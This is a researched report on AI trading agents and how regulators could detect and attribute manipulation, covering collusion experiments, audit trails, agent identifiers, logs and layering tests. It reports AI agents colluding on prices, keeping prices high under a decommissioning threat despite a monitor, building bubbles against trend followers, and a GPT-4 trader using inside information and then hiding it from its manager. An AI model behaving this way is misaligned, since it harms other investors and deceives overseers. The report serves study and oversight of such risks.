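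In the basic version, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to fix prices, but the sellers' asking prices moved closer together and stayed above $90 on average. When sellers could not send messages, their written reasoning still showed some inclination to coordinate, but after the first ten rounds they no longer asked for more than the competitive price.

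The researchers then varied the conditions. In some sessions, a message from the "CEO" warned sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would "decommission" them if their margins were too low. In others, the sellers learned that a monitor was reading their messages and that they could lose their licences for colluding. If the monitor, which was another AI agent, gave the messages its highest collusion score, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time from then on.

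| Condition | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages raised asking prices but not profits. Judging by the averages, the sellers completed roughly 43 of 150 possible trades with messages and 80 without, so their higher prices seem to have lost them many sales. Agrawal and colleagues ran only ten sessions each with and without messages, and profits varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

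The effect of pressure on prices is much clearer. Oversight lowered the average price by about $4 without pressure, but by only ten cents with it. The CEO's message said that management was tracking prices rather than total profit, and the sellers charged high prices without a clear gain in profit. An operator who chose a poor performance target could produce the same result by accident.

The experiment used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind the models available to retail traders in late 2026. It also gave all the sellers an obvious shared interest in a high price. Stock traders both buy and sell, so they would have to agree on when the price should rise and when it should fall.

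### The same model in many hands

Agents in the separate-owners case may have no way to send messages, but they can still move together because they run on the same model and read the same data. Even a weak resemblance adds up. Suppose each of the 100 agents orders 20 shares and is equally likely to buy or sell. If r is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the typical size (standard deviation) of their net order is

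20 × √(100 × (1 + 99r))

If the agents choose independently, their correlation r is zero and most purchases and sales cancel out, leaving a net order of around 200 shares. If they always make the same choice, the net order is 2,000 shares. A correlation of 0.1 gives about 660 shares, more than three times the figure for independent agents. Ordinary events such as an earnings report can produce correlations like this, so they also cause false alarms.

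Here, each agent would have placed the same order even if the other 99 had not existed. Collusion requires the agents' strategies to depend on one another, which is harder to achieve without messages.

### How Q-learning works

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that agents can learn to collude through nothing but prices and profits. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate, called Q, of the profit that the action will bring in that situation, both immediately and later on. After every trade, the agent updates one cell:

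new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′)]

Here s is the situation, x is the order the agent placed, and π is the profit it made. The next situation is s′, and max Q(s′) is the highest estimate in the row of the table for s′. The discount factor ρ sets how much future profits count, and α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The main simulations used ρ = 0.95 and α = 0.01. Suppose a cell holds 100, the agent earns 3, and the highest estimate in the row for s′ is also 100. The latest experience is then worth 3 + 0.95 × 100 = 98, and the cell moves from 100 to 99.98.

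The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. These random choices are very common at first and become rarer over time.

In the simulated market, a new asset trades in each period, and two agents know what it will be worth at the end. Noise traders place random orders. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset, buying when the price is below the asset's average value and selling when the price is above it. A market maker sees the combined orders of the agents and noise traders and sets the price.

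If the asset is worth more than usual, both agents want to buy it, but their purchases raise the price and reduce the profit on each share. Both would earn more if both bought less. But each could earn even more for one period by buying more while the other held back. The agents cannot communicate or see each other's orders. They know only the current value of the asset and the previous period's value and price.

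Dou and colleagues measured collusion on a scale from 0, the profit of two competing traders, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel that acts as a monopoly. When there was little noise, the agents averaged about 0.75. They earned only roughly 10% more than competing traders would, because a cartel of two has little to gain in this market. The paper's formulas imply that competing traders would earn about 49 units each and traders in a perfect cartel about 55, while the agents earned about 54.

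The potential gain from collusion grows with the number of traders. Under the same formulas, a perfect cartel of n traders earns (n + 1)² / (4n) times as much as n competitors, which is 1.125 times for two traders and about 2.8 times for nine. But larger groups found it harder to collude. In the low-noise market, the agents' score fell as their number rose from four to nine, the largest group in the study.

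### Punishment when there is little noise

When there was little noise, the agents learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously after a moderate price and aggressively after an extreme one. An extreme price usually meant that someone had traded too much, so the aggressive trading worked as a punishment.

The strategy developed in stages. Early on, both agents often acted at random, and large orders did better on average in every situation. As random choices became rarer, both agents kept placing large orders. This led to extreme prices and low profits, so the estimates in the rows for extreme prices fell.

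Those low estimates then affected what the agents did after a moderate price. A large order earned a good profit once but was followed by an extreme price. Through the max Q(s′) term, the low estimates for extreme prices gradually pulled down the estimate for the large order. The agents rarely tried small orders, so the estimate for those barely changed. Eventually the estimate for small orders was higher, and both agents switched to them. Their profits rose, which reinforced the change. After an extreme price, large orders still had the highest estimate, which preserved the punishment.

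Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing one trained agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. It made an extra profit at the other's expense, but in the next period both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also disturbed the price with unexpected noise orders. The agents ignored a very small disturbance but responded to three larger ones with about equal force, as expected under a trigger strategy. When the researchers hid the previous price from the agents, the extra profit disappeared.

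The agents had only a table in which some orders had higher estimates than others. They had no representation of a rival or an agreement, and didn't reason about either.

### Caution that comes from bad luck

With a lot of noise, an agent can infer little from the price about what the other agent did, so punishment cannot work. The agents still earned about 54 units each because they had wrongly learned to avoid large orders, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

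Suppose a large order is worth 10 on average and a small one 9. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the agent, the price jumps and the large order does badly. A few such results might lower the agent's estimate of a large order's value to 8. The agent then prefers small orders and seldom tries a large one again, so the mistake persists. If good luck instead raises the estimate to 12, the agent keeps placing large orders, and further experience brings the estimate back towards 10. Noise affects large orders more than small ones, so agents tend to stop placing large orders.

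When the researchers forced one agent to trade aggressively in this market, the other lost money but did not respond. The effect was stronger with a higher α, because a few bad results then outweighed a long record of good ones. When α was very close to zero, most of the extra profit disappeared. Dou and colleagues call the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning "artificial stupidity".

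The source of the profit also differed. With little noise, the two agents gained about 108 units per period from investors who ignored news. With a lot of noise, these investors lost 88 units and the noise traders lost 20. In both cases, the agents made real trades, placed no decoy orders, and traded less than they would have if they had competed, so surveillance that looks for suspicious orders would find little.

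### Bubbles that agents build together

A follow-up study by the same three researchers comes closer to market manipulation. They gave the agents a planning component that helps them anticipate how current trades will affect later opportunities. They also added trend followers, investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes an example that begins with a genuine increase in an asset's value. The agents buy together and push the price above that value, which draws in the trend followers. The agents then sell together, and the price comes back down. They profit at the trend followers' expense.

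Such a plan is harder to sustain than joint restraint, for two reasons given in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026). Once a large bubble has formed, each agent does better by abandoning the plan, for instance by selling before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing an agent that failed to buy. Without communicating, the agents overcame both problems with a more elaborate form of the price-trigger strategy. They also learned to push prices below the asset's value. These destabilising strategies emerged when trend following was strong.

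This resembles the profit-goal case, except that several agents, each pursuing its own profit, found the scheme together. Each agent's orders would be real purchases followed by real sales, as in open-market manipulation.

### The objection that this is how markets work

The financial columnist Aaron Brown has objected that this kind of behaviour is simply how markets work. The objection has some merit. Large investors routinely limit their orders to avoid moving the price, and everyone watches prices for signs of what others are doing. Traders who lose heavily with a strategy often give it up, sometimes too soon. Traders were also buying ahead of trend followers long before AI.

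But ordinary restraint does not explain the low-noise results. The competitive benchmark assumes that each trader limits its orders to protect its own profit. The agents held back more than that, and the extra profit vanished when they could no longer see the previous price, which a merely careful trader would not need. Goldstein adds that regulators have looked for evidence of communication or intent because they assumed that people could hardly sustain collusion without them. If algorithms can, looking for that evidence no longer protects other investors.

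Brown's objection applies more strongly to over-pruning. Those agents did not monitor or punish each other, and "collusion" is an odd word for two programs that have independently learned to be too cautious. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results: profits that are above the competitive level and that an agent could briefly increase at the others' expense. This definition is reasonable for studying how well a market works, but the law may require an agreement.

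The planning agents' trading is the hardest to defend as normal market behaviour, because they profited by moving the price away from a value they knew. A human trader who does this alone also takes advantage of trend followers, so the objection that this is normal still has some force. But anyone who raises it would have to explain why several traders doing this together is no worse than one.

### From simulations to live markets

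These experiments show that agents can learn to manipulate or collude without being told to, at least in markets that reward it. But we can't infer from them how often this happens in real trading. Dou and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and as a proof of concept.

Agents in the simulations needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one decision per second during normal trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take about 8,500. At a thousand decisions per second, the fastest runs would fit into a single trading day. Slower agents would have to do most of their learning in a simulator, and the real market might not respond in the same way.

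The 100 accounts in the running example also differ greatly from the two agents in the study. In the simulations, each agent's typical order was around 100 units, and punishment was the main mechanism only when the typical random order was below about 3 units. At that level, the agents' own trading almost entirely determined the price. Even if the 100 accounts briefly made up 60% of trading, as in the half-minute calculated earlier, the remaining orders would probably hide what any one account had done. If such accounts acted together, a shared model would be a more likely cause than mutual punishment.

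Many of the agents now available to retail investors do not learn this way. A language model that follows a customer's typed instructions does not update a table after every trade. The metal auction is a better guide to how such agents behave, but it had only ten traders and no outside news.

Goldstein is more confident that the results carry over to real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in real life, but he argues that this is much less of a concern with algorithms, because they don't react to being in an experiment. That may be true of a Q-learning agent, but a real market would still differ from the simulated one. Real competitors can enter when they see unusual profits, adjust to an agent that moves prices predictably, or use better algorithms. The simulations held the number of agents fixed in each run. When the agents' algorithms differed, an agent in the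 noisy market could gain by learning more accurately than its rival. In one extension, agents that could choose their own α still settled on crude learning, but only against others making the same choice.

Some evidence of algorithmic collusion comes from outside the laboratory, though not from stock markets. Dou and colleagues cite work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to higher prices. Petrol stations post their prices openly and face a few nearby rivals, so they can see and answer a price cut more easily than traders can identify a large order in a busy stock.

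AI-driven investing may also be too small for its effects to show up in market prices. Klement (2026) wrote in November, in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, that he had to rely on simulations because such investing did not yet make up a major share of trading. As it grows, researchers will still face the problem Goldstein notes, that the available market data do not show which traders use which algorithms.

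## What trading records show about who is behind an order

Regulators' records are much fuller than the market data available to researchers. In the United States, regulators can follow a stock order from the broker to the exchange and connect it to a coded customer number. But these records don't show which AI model chose the order or what its instructions were.

### One order, step by step

Suppose one of the 100 agents in the running example enters an order to buy 20 shares at $19.99 and cancels it six seconds later.

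| Step | What is on record | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the order | Its instructions, model version and data, if anyone keeps them | The operator, and perhaps the agent's supplier |
| The broker receives the order | Account, customer's name, time, price and size | The broker, and regulators on request |
| The broker reports it to a central audit trail | Time, price and size, with coded account and customer numbers | Regulatory staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges |
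| The exchange adds it to the order book | Broker, time, price and size | The exchange and regulators; the public sees at most the price and size |
| The agent cancels the order | The cancellation and its time | The broker, the exchange and regulators |

The central record is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers US stocks and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report to it whenever they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Each firm numbers the order separately, and CAT's software links these numbers into a single history, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). An investigator can therefore trace a cancelled order at an exchange back to the account it came from.

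Regulators still use an older system, known as blue sheets. They ask a broker for a list of trades, and the broker returns it with the customers' names and taxpayer numbers. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they would omit the 20-share order and most of Avalon's layering. In the instance with 67 sell orders, a blue sheet would show the one that traded and the 1,200 shares the trader bought, but none of the 66 decoys.

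### One number for each customer

CAT's main advance for linking accounts is its customer ID. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), issued on 13 January, describes how the system creates one. The broker uses a fixed formula to turn the customer's Social Security number into a string of characters. It sends the string, but not the number itself, to a separate part of CAT, where a second formula turns it into the customer ID. The broker never sees this ID. Since the same number always produces the same ID, someone with accounts at ten brokers has the same ID at all of them.

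This would have helped with James O'Brien, whose 18 accounts at 14 brokers were all in his own name or his wife's, so a search for two IDs would have found them all. But the exchanges and FINRA did not report CAT as fully implemented until July 2024, almost four years after his scheme ended.

CAT's definition of a customer also includes anyone whose trading instructions the broker may accept. If one operator had formal authority over all 100 accounts in the running example, a single search could find them all. The definition refers to persons, so an AI agent gets no ID of its own.

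Under a separate rule for large traders, anyone who controls accounts that together trade at least two million shares or $20 million in a day must register with the SEC and give brokers an identification number. The 100 accounts together trade only 10,000 shares a day in one stock, but to make $1 million a month at Milrud's margins, they would have to trade about 400 stocks, or four million shares a day. An unregistered operator would then be breaking the rule regardless of the purpose of the trades, though investigators would still need to show that one person controlled the accounts.

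### The removal of names

The SEC originally planned for CAT to hold customers' names and other personal details. In 2020, it let brokers leave out Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025, it dropped the requirement to report names, addresses and birth years for Americans with a Social Security or taxpayer number. The January 2026 order extended this exemption to all customers, including companies and foreigners, and required CAT's operator to delete the details it already held.

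A regulator who wants a name must now ask the broker. In the running example, that means asking ten brokers about ten accounts each, which is slower but feasible. Regulators can also no longer use CAT to compare personal details across brokers before they suspect anyone, and that is harder to replace. Several accounts in different names at the same address might be a reason to look more closely, but CAT no longer holds the addresses.

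The main argument for removing the details was that a database of every investor is an attractive target for hackers. In July, after a leak of SEC case files, the American Securities Association, a trade group, renewed its call to remove retail investors' identifiers from CAT (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*).

Some critics also object to the coded ID. SIFMA, another trade group, told the SEC that once a regulator has matched an ID to a person, it can follow that person's trading indefinitely, even without evidence of wrongdoing. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out that there are only about a billion possible Social Security numbers. Anyone who obtained the intermediate strings could run every number through the formula and look for matches. The SEC answered that CAT keeps the strings in an isolated database that very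 few people can access. It also said that CAT needs the strings to recognise returning customers, since otherwise it would give the same person a new ID each time.

Despite its security concerns, the Financial Information Forum opposed a suggestion to save money by deleting customer IDs. It said this would cut costs by only 1.88% to 2.61% and would remove CAT's core function of following one customer across accounts and brokers.

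CAT IDs may be less reliable for foreign customers. Two brokers will produce the same ID for a customer only if they start from the same number, and they may not do so if the customer has no standard one. Of the 143,793 foreign companies and other legal entities in CAT, 107,503 had neither an international entity number nor a US employer number. They all have a CAT ID, and the exchanges and FINRA expect to be able to follow them across brokers.

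### CAT's finances and legal position

In 2016, the SEC expected CAT to cost about $56 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the budget for 2026, after cuts, is about $156 million. The cost is higher than expected partly because CAT's designers planned for about 15 trillion records a year, but it took in 154 trillion in 2024.

Brokers and exchanges pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and some have gone to court over it. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to divide the costs. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), issued on 16 March, approved a revised method, which the American Securities Association and others challenged within days. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require CAT at all. As of April, that case was on hold until mid-July. Meanwhile, brokers have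 been paying a fee meant to cover costs from May to the end of December 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

On 20 November, the SEC proposed to take over CAT from the exchanges and FINRA and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would send the SEC or its appointee "substantially the same information" as now (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that FINRA, Nasdaq, Citadel and SIFMA had all supported funding by Congress. The advocacy group Better Markets said the SEC should secure the money before it takes control (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system*, 2026). This concern is reasonable because Congress could later cut the budget for surveillance without changing any rule on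 manipulation.

The proposal would also require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. The clocks of two compliant brokers could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds. Trading software can react faster than that, so the records would not always show which of two accounts acted first.

Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule. In the meantime, CAT continues under the existing rules. If the reported information stays substantially the same, regulators won't learn anything new about AI agents from the change of ownership.

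### Codes for algorithms in Europe and India

EU regulators routinely receive the kind of customer detail that the SEC has removed from CAT. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, brokers and trading firms report each completed trade to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. For an individual customer, the report gives a name, date of birth and national identifier, such as a passport number. The UK kept the same rules in its own law when it left the EU.

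The report also has a field for whoever made the investment decision within the firm and another for whoever decided how to execute it. If an algorithm made either decision, the firm enters a code it has assigned to that program or strategy. The firm must use the code consistently and can't reuse it for another algorithm. A regulator can so see that the same program was behind two trades by one firm, but can't tell the program's goal from the code.

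These fields would be little help with the 100 retail accounts. They cover decisions made inside the reporting firm, so the broker leaves the investment-decision field empty when the customer decides. An agent that a customer connects to an account acts for the customer, and its trades would probably look the same as trades the customer entered by hand. The field would be more useful if the broker managed the customer's money with its own AI.

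Transaction reports also leave out orders that never trade. European exchanges record those orders separately, with similar codes for algorithms, and must keep the records for five years and give them to regulators on request. A regulator investigating spoofing would have to combine the two sets of records.

India comes closer to labelling the agents themselves. In a February 2025 circular on retail algorithmic trading, its securities regulator, SEBI, required every algorithmic order to carry a unique identifier provided by the exchange. Outside suppliers must register their algorithms with the exchange through a broker. In the separate-owners case, orders from 100 strangers using the same registered product would carry the same identifier, so investigators would not have to infer a common source from the trades.

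Indian investors who write their own trading programs have to register them only if the programs send more than ten orders a second, the threshold set by the exchanges. An agent that trades 100 shares a day would be far below that. The rules also suit fixed programs better than language models. A supplier that keeps its method secret must register the algorithm again whenever the logic changes, but it is unclear whether a new version of the underlying language model or a new instruction from a customer would count as such a change.

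### Public blockchains

On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can search the permanent record of completed trades without a regulator's permission. The record shows which address sent each trade and where that address got its money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, counts such records among the strongest kinds of evidence about what an agent did, because the agent cannot rewrite them.

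A blockchain address does not identify its owner. Anyone can create a thousand addresses for free without giving a name, which is how CLS Global could offer clients trading from "up to a thousand" wallets. An investigator might trace the money to an account at a large crypto exchange that has checked the owner's identity, but the money may instead lead to an exchange that has not, or to one that ignores foreign requests for information.

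Many crypto trades never reach a blockchain. When two customers of the same exchange trade with each other, the exchange usually just updates its own books, and the blockchain shows only their deposits and withdrawals. Regulators then depend on the internal records of an exchange that may have profited from fake volume. The public can learn much more about trades from a blockchain than from CAT, but regulators can learn less about who made them.

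### Where the chain of attribution breaks

To attribute an order, an investigator has to connect it to an account, the account to its owner, the owner to the operator, and the operator to a particular agent and instruction. Each connection depends on different records.

Connecting an order to an account is usually easy in the US stock market. Identifying the person behind the order is harder when many people trade through one account, as Avalon's traders did through a master account at Lek Securities. A foreign broker may also use a single account at an American firm for all its customers. CAT would then lead to the foreign broker, and the SEC would need that broker or its regulator to identify the customer. If the 100 accounts were at ten foreign brokers, US records might show only ten customers.

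The name on an account may also be wrong. Harsh Patel allegedly opened three accounts in a relative's name without the relative's knowledge. CAT would have assigned those accounts the relative's ID, because it converts whatever number the broker provides, regardless of who entered it.

Patel's friend, by contrast, was the real owner of two accounts and let him use them. This made the friend a nominee, someone who lends their name to an account that another person controls. In such cases the records link the account to its correct owner but don't link the owner to the operator. If the operator of the running example used 100 nominees, CAT would show 100 people with 100 IDs, just as it would for 100 unconnected customers. Investigators can't tell the two cases apart until they find shared money, devices or behaviour.

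The last connection, from the operator to the agent, has almost no official record. Ren and colleagues write that an order audit trail shows what an agent ordered "but no longer why". Older trading programs had written rules that an investigator could read, but a language model's behaviour depends on its version, instructions, stored memory and the data it has just received. Even if CAT identified all 100 accounts and their true owner, the instructed and profit-goal cases would look the same.

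Records that cover only some markets can also hide why someone would accept a loss. CAT includes shares and listed options, so it would have covered both sides of Avalon's trades in Deckers, but it does not include futures, cryptocurrencies or private contracts. If an agent lost money on shares to gain more on a benchmark contract, as in the earlier example, CAT would show only the loss. Europe has a similar problem because the UK and the EU stopped exchanging transaction reports automatically after Brexit.

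### Registered agent identifiers

One way to fill the last gap would be to give every trading agent a registered number and attach it to each order. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which other controls depend. It notes that a company can govern all its own agents, but that agents from many organisations need shared rules or public infrastructure. Likewise, one operator could easily label its 100 trading agents, but agents run by 100 unconnected people would be labelled only if the supplier or broker did it for them.

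The number's usefulness depends on what it identifies. A number for the product would be most useful in the separate-owners case, as in India, but on its own it would group far too many accounts. If a third of Robinhood's roughly 150,000 agentic accounts used the same model, the 100 accounts in the running example would be only one in every 500 accounts with that number. A number for each deployment, meaning one operator's setup, would be more useful in the instructed and profit-goal cases, because all 100 accounts would share it.

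A dishonest operator could register 100 separate deployments under nominees' names, or not register at all. Honest customers may fail to register too. Agents can trade through the screens people use as well as through the connections brokers provide for software, so a broker might mistake an agent's orders for a person's. An exchange could refuse untagged orders from known software connections, but it can't tag orders from agents that nobody has identified.

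The cost of marking agents' orders would vary by broker. Robinhood already keeps agents' trades in separate accounts, so it could mark those orders fairly cheaply. A small broker that doesn't know which of its customers use agents would have to find out. A product number poses little privacy risk, but a deployment number would let regulators follow one person's agent across brokers, so SIFMA's objection to customer IDs would apply equally to deployment numbers.

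### A named controlling person

Regulators could also require brokers to record who sets each agent's goal and can switch it off. CAT rules already define anyone with formal authority over an account as a customer, so this would apply the same idea to people who control the trading software. The record could identify the person by CAT ID to avoid putting names back into the database.

If the operator answered truthfully, one ID would connect all 100 accounts in both the instructed and profit-goal cases. The records would not show whether the operator had asked for manipulation or only for profit. In the separate-owners case, the records would list 100 different controllers, making a single hidden operator less likely.

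Someone who already uses nominees would probably name them as the controllers too. The requirement would still help somewhat, because the operator or the nominee would have to make a specific false statement, which investigators could compare with bank records and messages like those that tied the accounts to Patel.

Software can also make the link between a person and an order harder to fake. Ren and colleagues describe a design in which an agent can only propose a trade. Separate software checks who is asking, what they may trade and whether they have the necessary approvals, and then issues a one-time token for that exact order. In a small test, an agent without such checks accepted all 36 unauthorised requests, and one with rules written into its prompt accepted 20. The design with separate software accepted none of them and still allowed all eight valid requests. It would give investigators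 a reliable record of whose authority an order used, but a nominee could let someone else trade under their authority as easily as under their name.

### The model version

A record of the model version would help most when the accounts have separate owners. Suppose the supplier updates its model one night, and the next morning the agents in 100 accounts start buying at the same times. If other accounts still on the old version don't, the update is a likely cause. Without version records, investigators might see only that 100 accounts with unrelated owners had suddenly started buying at the same times.

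Investigators also need an accurate record of the model version to replay a decision. They could give the same model the owners' original instructions and market data and see whether it buys again. If it usually does, they don't need a secret operator to explain the pattern. They would need many reruns, because a different answer could come from chance as well as from a changed input or model. In a study that Ren and colleagues cite, frontier models were only 50% to 96% repeatable on identical inputs.

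The version name would not show whether an operator told its agents to manipulate the market or only gave them a profit goal. An operator running a modified model privately could also report any name. Suppliers of commercial models sometimes update them without notice, so even an honest customer may not know which version placed an order. The supplier would have to provide that information.

A short version code would add little to the cost of reporting, but keeping the old models in working order would be more expensive. Cases often take years to reach court, and a supplier may have retired many models by then. Suppliers may also resist, for commercial reasons, giving outsiders access to them.

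### Logs of prompts and tool calls

Among these proposals, only logs could directly distinguish the instructed case from the profit-goal case, because they would contain the operator's instructions (prompts). They would also record the agent's uses of other software (tool calls), such as price checks and orders. In the separate-owners case, the logs would show different instructions from 100 people and no sign of a shared plan.

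Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: the data the agent used and when it arrived, the agent's stated reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human approval or override. The studies they reviewed each recorded at most three of these. Few recorded outside evidence, such as a broker's statement, that could confirm the agent's account.

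The agent's explanation is the least reliable part of a log. In one experiment covered by the survey, researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader and gave it inside information. The model used the information more often than not, and usually left that out when it explained the trade to its manager. Prompts and tool calls are more dependable, particularly if the broker or the model's supplier keeps them. An operator who stores the only copy can edit or delete it, or can give the instruction to manipulate through a channel that isn't logged. Even with a genuine log, a court still has to decide what the operator intended.

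Existing rules don't clearly require anyone to keep an AI agent's logs. US brokers must store their firm's electronic books and records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, but it is unsettled whether an agent's prompts and memory count as part of them. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems, but it doesn't list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. Six months would often be too short. The SEC sued Cerisano, Khachatryan and Patel more than a year after their alleged schemes ended, and it may not have requested records until long after the first trades.

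The Dutch regulator, the AFM, also warns in *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) that weak audit trails and limited transparency from outside suppliers may complicate oversight. It calls for clear accountability rules before AI trading agents are used more widely. It does not prescribe a format for logs, and according to Ren and colleagues, none of the main supervisory texts does.

Storage would probably be affordable for a large broker. If each of Robinhood's nearly 30 million daily agent transactions produced 100 kilobytes of logs, the total would be about three terabytes a day. Small brokers might find the software and staff more of a burden than the storage.

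Privacy is a more serious objection. People may tell an agent about their debts, illnesses or plans for divorce when they explain how they want to invest. A central database of those conversations would be more sensitive than the names and addresses that the SEC has just removed from CAT. Brokers could instead keep the logs themselves and send regulators only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code calculated from its contents. Regulators could then detect later changes to a log, because its fingerprint would no longer match, but they could not tell whether the log was complete when the broker made it.

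## How surveillance flags a pattern in one account

In early 2022, FINRA was processing more than 200 billion market events a day, according to its *Deep Learning* (2022). That is too many for people to read, so software searches the records for suspicious groups of orders and raises an alert when it finds one. The simplest tests cover one account at a time.

### From orders to an alert

The SEC's *Complaint* against Avalon gives an example from 20 July 2015 involving shares of the outdoor retailer Cabela's. The best bid was $51.09. Over 21 seconds, an Avalon trader entered 16 buy orders for a total of 3,500 shares, mostly at rising prices, and then two orders to sell 1,600 shares at $51.23. Other traders bought 1,400 of those shares, but only 100 of the 3,500 shares in the buy orders traded. The trader cancelled the remaining orders and repeated the pattern in the opposite direction to buy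 the shares back more cheaply.

Surveillance software receives this as a series of messages, one for each new order, trade or cancellation. It groups the messages by account, stock and time, and calculates measurements known as features:

| Feature | Calculation | Cabela's |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance in orders | 16 buy orders, 2 sell orders | 8 to 1 |
| Imbalance in shares | 3,500 to buy, 1,600 to sell | 2.2 to 1 |
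| Cancellation rate | 3,400 of the 3,500 shares to buy | 97% |
| Time to cancel | First buy order to last cancellation | At most 38 seconds |
| Price move | Best bid at the start to sale price | 14 cents |
| Profit after reversal | Shares sold, then bought back | About $230 |

Because honest traders also cancel orders often, a typical rule combines several features and raises an alert only if each one passes a threshold. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false alarms but miss more schemes.

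The design of a rule matters as much as its thresholds. In the Cabela's example, the trader entered 14 more buy orders than sell orders, above the original limit of ten in Lek's 2013 control. But the control worked only if the trader's real order was already in the book. The decoys came first, so even the original limit would not have stopped them.

An analyst then reviews the alert, usually by comparing the orders with the price, the customer's other trading and any news about the company. If the analyst still suspects manipulation, a broker may question the customer and file a report with the Treasury, while FINRA may refer the case to the SEC. FINRA also sends brokers a monthly list of possible layering and spoofing in their orders. According to FINRA's *Potential Manipulation Report*, each entry includes the stock, the times of the first and last orders, the best prices at those times,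 and the number of orders and shares.

An alert is useful only if someone follows it up. FINRA's *Manipulative Trading* lists faults the regulator has found at brokers, including badly chosen thresholds, late reviews and undocumented findings. Some reviews also missed patterns that ran over several days, involved several customers or set off different types of alert. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that FINRA still cites brokers for failing to investigate, escalate and report suspicious activity.

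### Hendershott's test for layering

The SEC's expert in the Lek case, Terrence Hendershott, wrote a test for layering that anyone can follow by hand. Judge Denise Cote, who later ruled on O'Brien's penalties, set it out in her March 2019 opinion on the expert witnesses (Cote (2019), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al*). Hendershott called the side with more orders "loud" and the other side "quiet". He looked for groups of orders, known as loops, that met five conditions:

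1. The trader placed both buy and sell orders in the same stock.
2. Every order had traded or been cancelled within 60 seconds.
3. The loud side had at least twice as many orders and twice as many shares as the quiet side, and the loop contained more than three orders.
4. At least three times as many shares traded on the quiet side as on the loud side.
5. The trader placed no loud order more than one second after the last trade or cancellation on the quiet side.

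The fourth condition is meant to exclude market makers, who want both their buy and sell orders to trade. The first half of the Cabela's example meets all five conditions, though its imbalance in shares is only just large enough.

About two million of Avalon's loops met the first three conditions, and 675,504 met all five. Those loops brought in about $31 each on average and together accounted for over 45% of Avalon's trading revenue but less than 5% of its volume.

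Hendershott then checked whether the loops could have an innocent explanation. Traders cancelled 85% of the loud orders within three seconds of the last trade or cancellation on the quiet side, which fits orders that had served their purpose. When Avalon's traders already held shares, their loud orders were buy orders 88% of the time, whereas a market maker who holds a lot of a stock usually tries to sell some of it to reduce risk.

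He ran two further checks on 87,000 loops from three sub-accounts. If the loud orders had no effect, the price should have moved in Avalon's favour about half the time. It did in 62% of the loops with loud buying and 64% of those with loud selling. The second check compared trade prices with the market price five minutes later. On average, the quiet trades made money and the loud ones lost it, so the loud orders made little sense as a strategy of their own.

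### Why the court accepted it

Lek's lawyers objected that Hendershott's thresholds did not appear in any law or academic article. Their expert, David Ross, pointed out that far fewer loops would qualify if both ratios were ten to one. The Cabela's example would no longer qualify. Cote accepted the test because its steps followed from a description of layering that both sides broadly agreed on, and because any expert could apply them to any set of trades. She also considered the thresholds conservative and gave weight to the follow-up checks.

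Ross also noted that in seven months of 2016, FINRA flagged only a fifth of the loops that Hendershott found. Cote answered that an expert doesn't have to use a regulator's method, since regulators have different tasks and may need simpler tests. That was enough to admit the evidence, but it doesn't show whether FINRA missed most of the layering or Hendershott's test included a lot of trading that FINRA had reason to ignore.

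Another complaint was that Hendershott's analysis suffered from "selection bias", because most of Avalon's trading fell outside the loops. Cote called this a misuse of the term. Hendershott had applied his test to all of Avalon's orders and did not claim that those outside the loops were innocent. But he had not tested a group of honest traders, so his results can't show how often the test would flag them. A regulator would need that figure to decide whether to run the test on the whole market, although a court can judge one firm without it.

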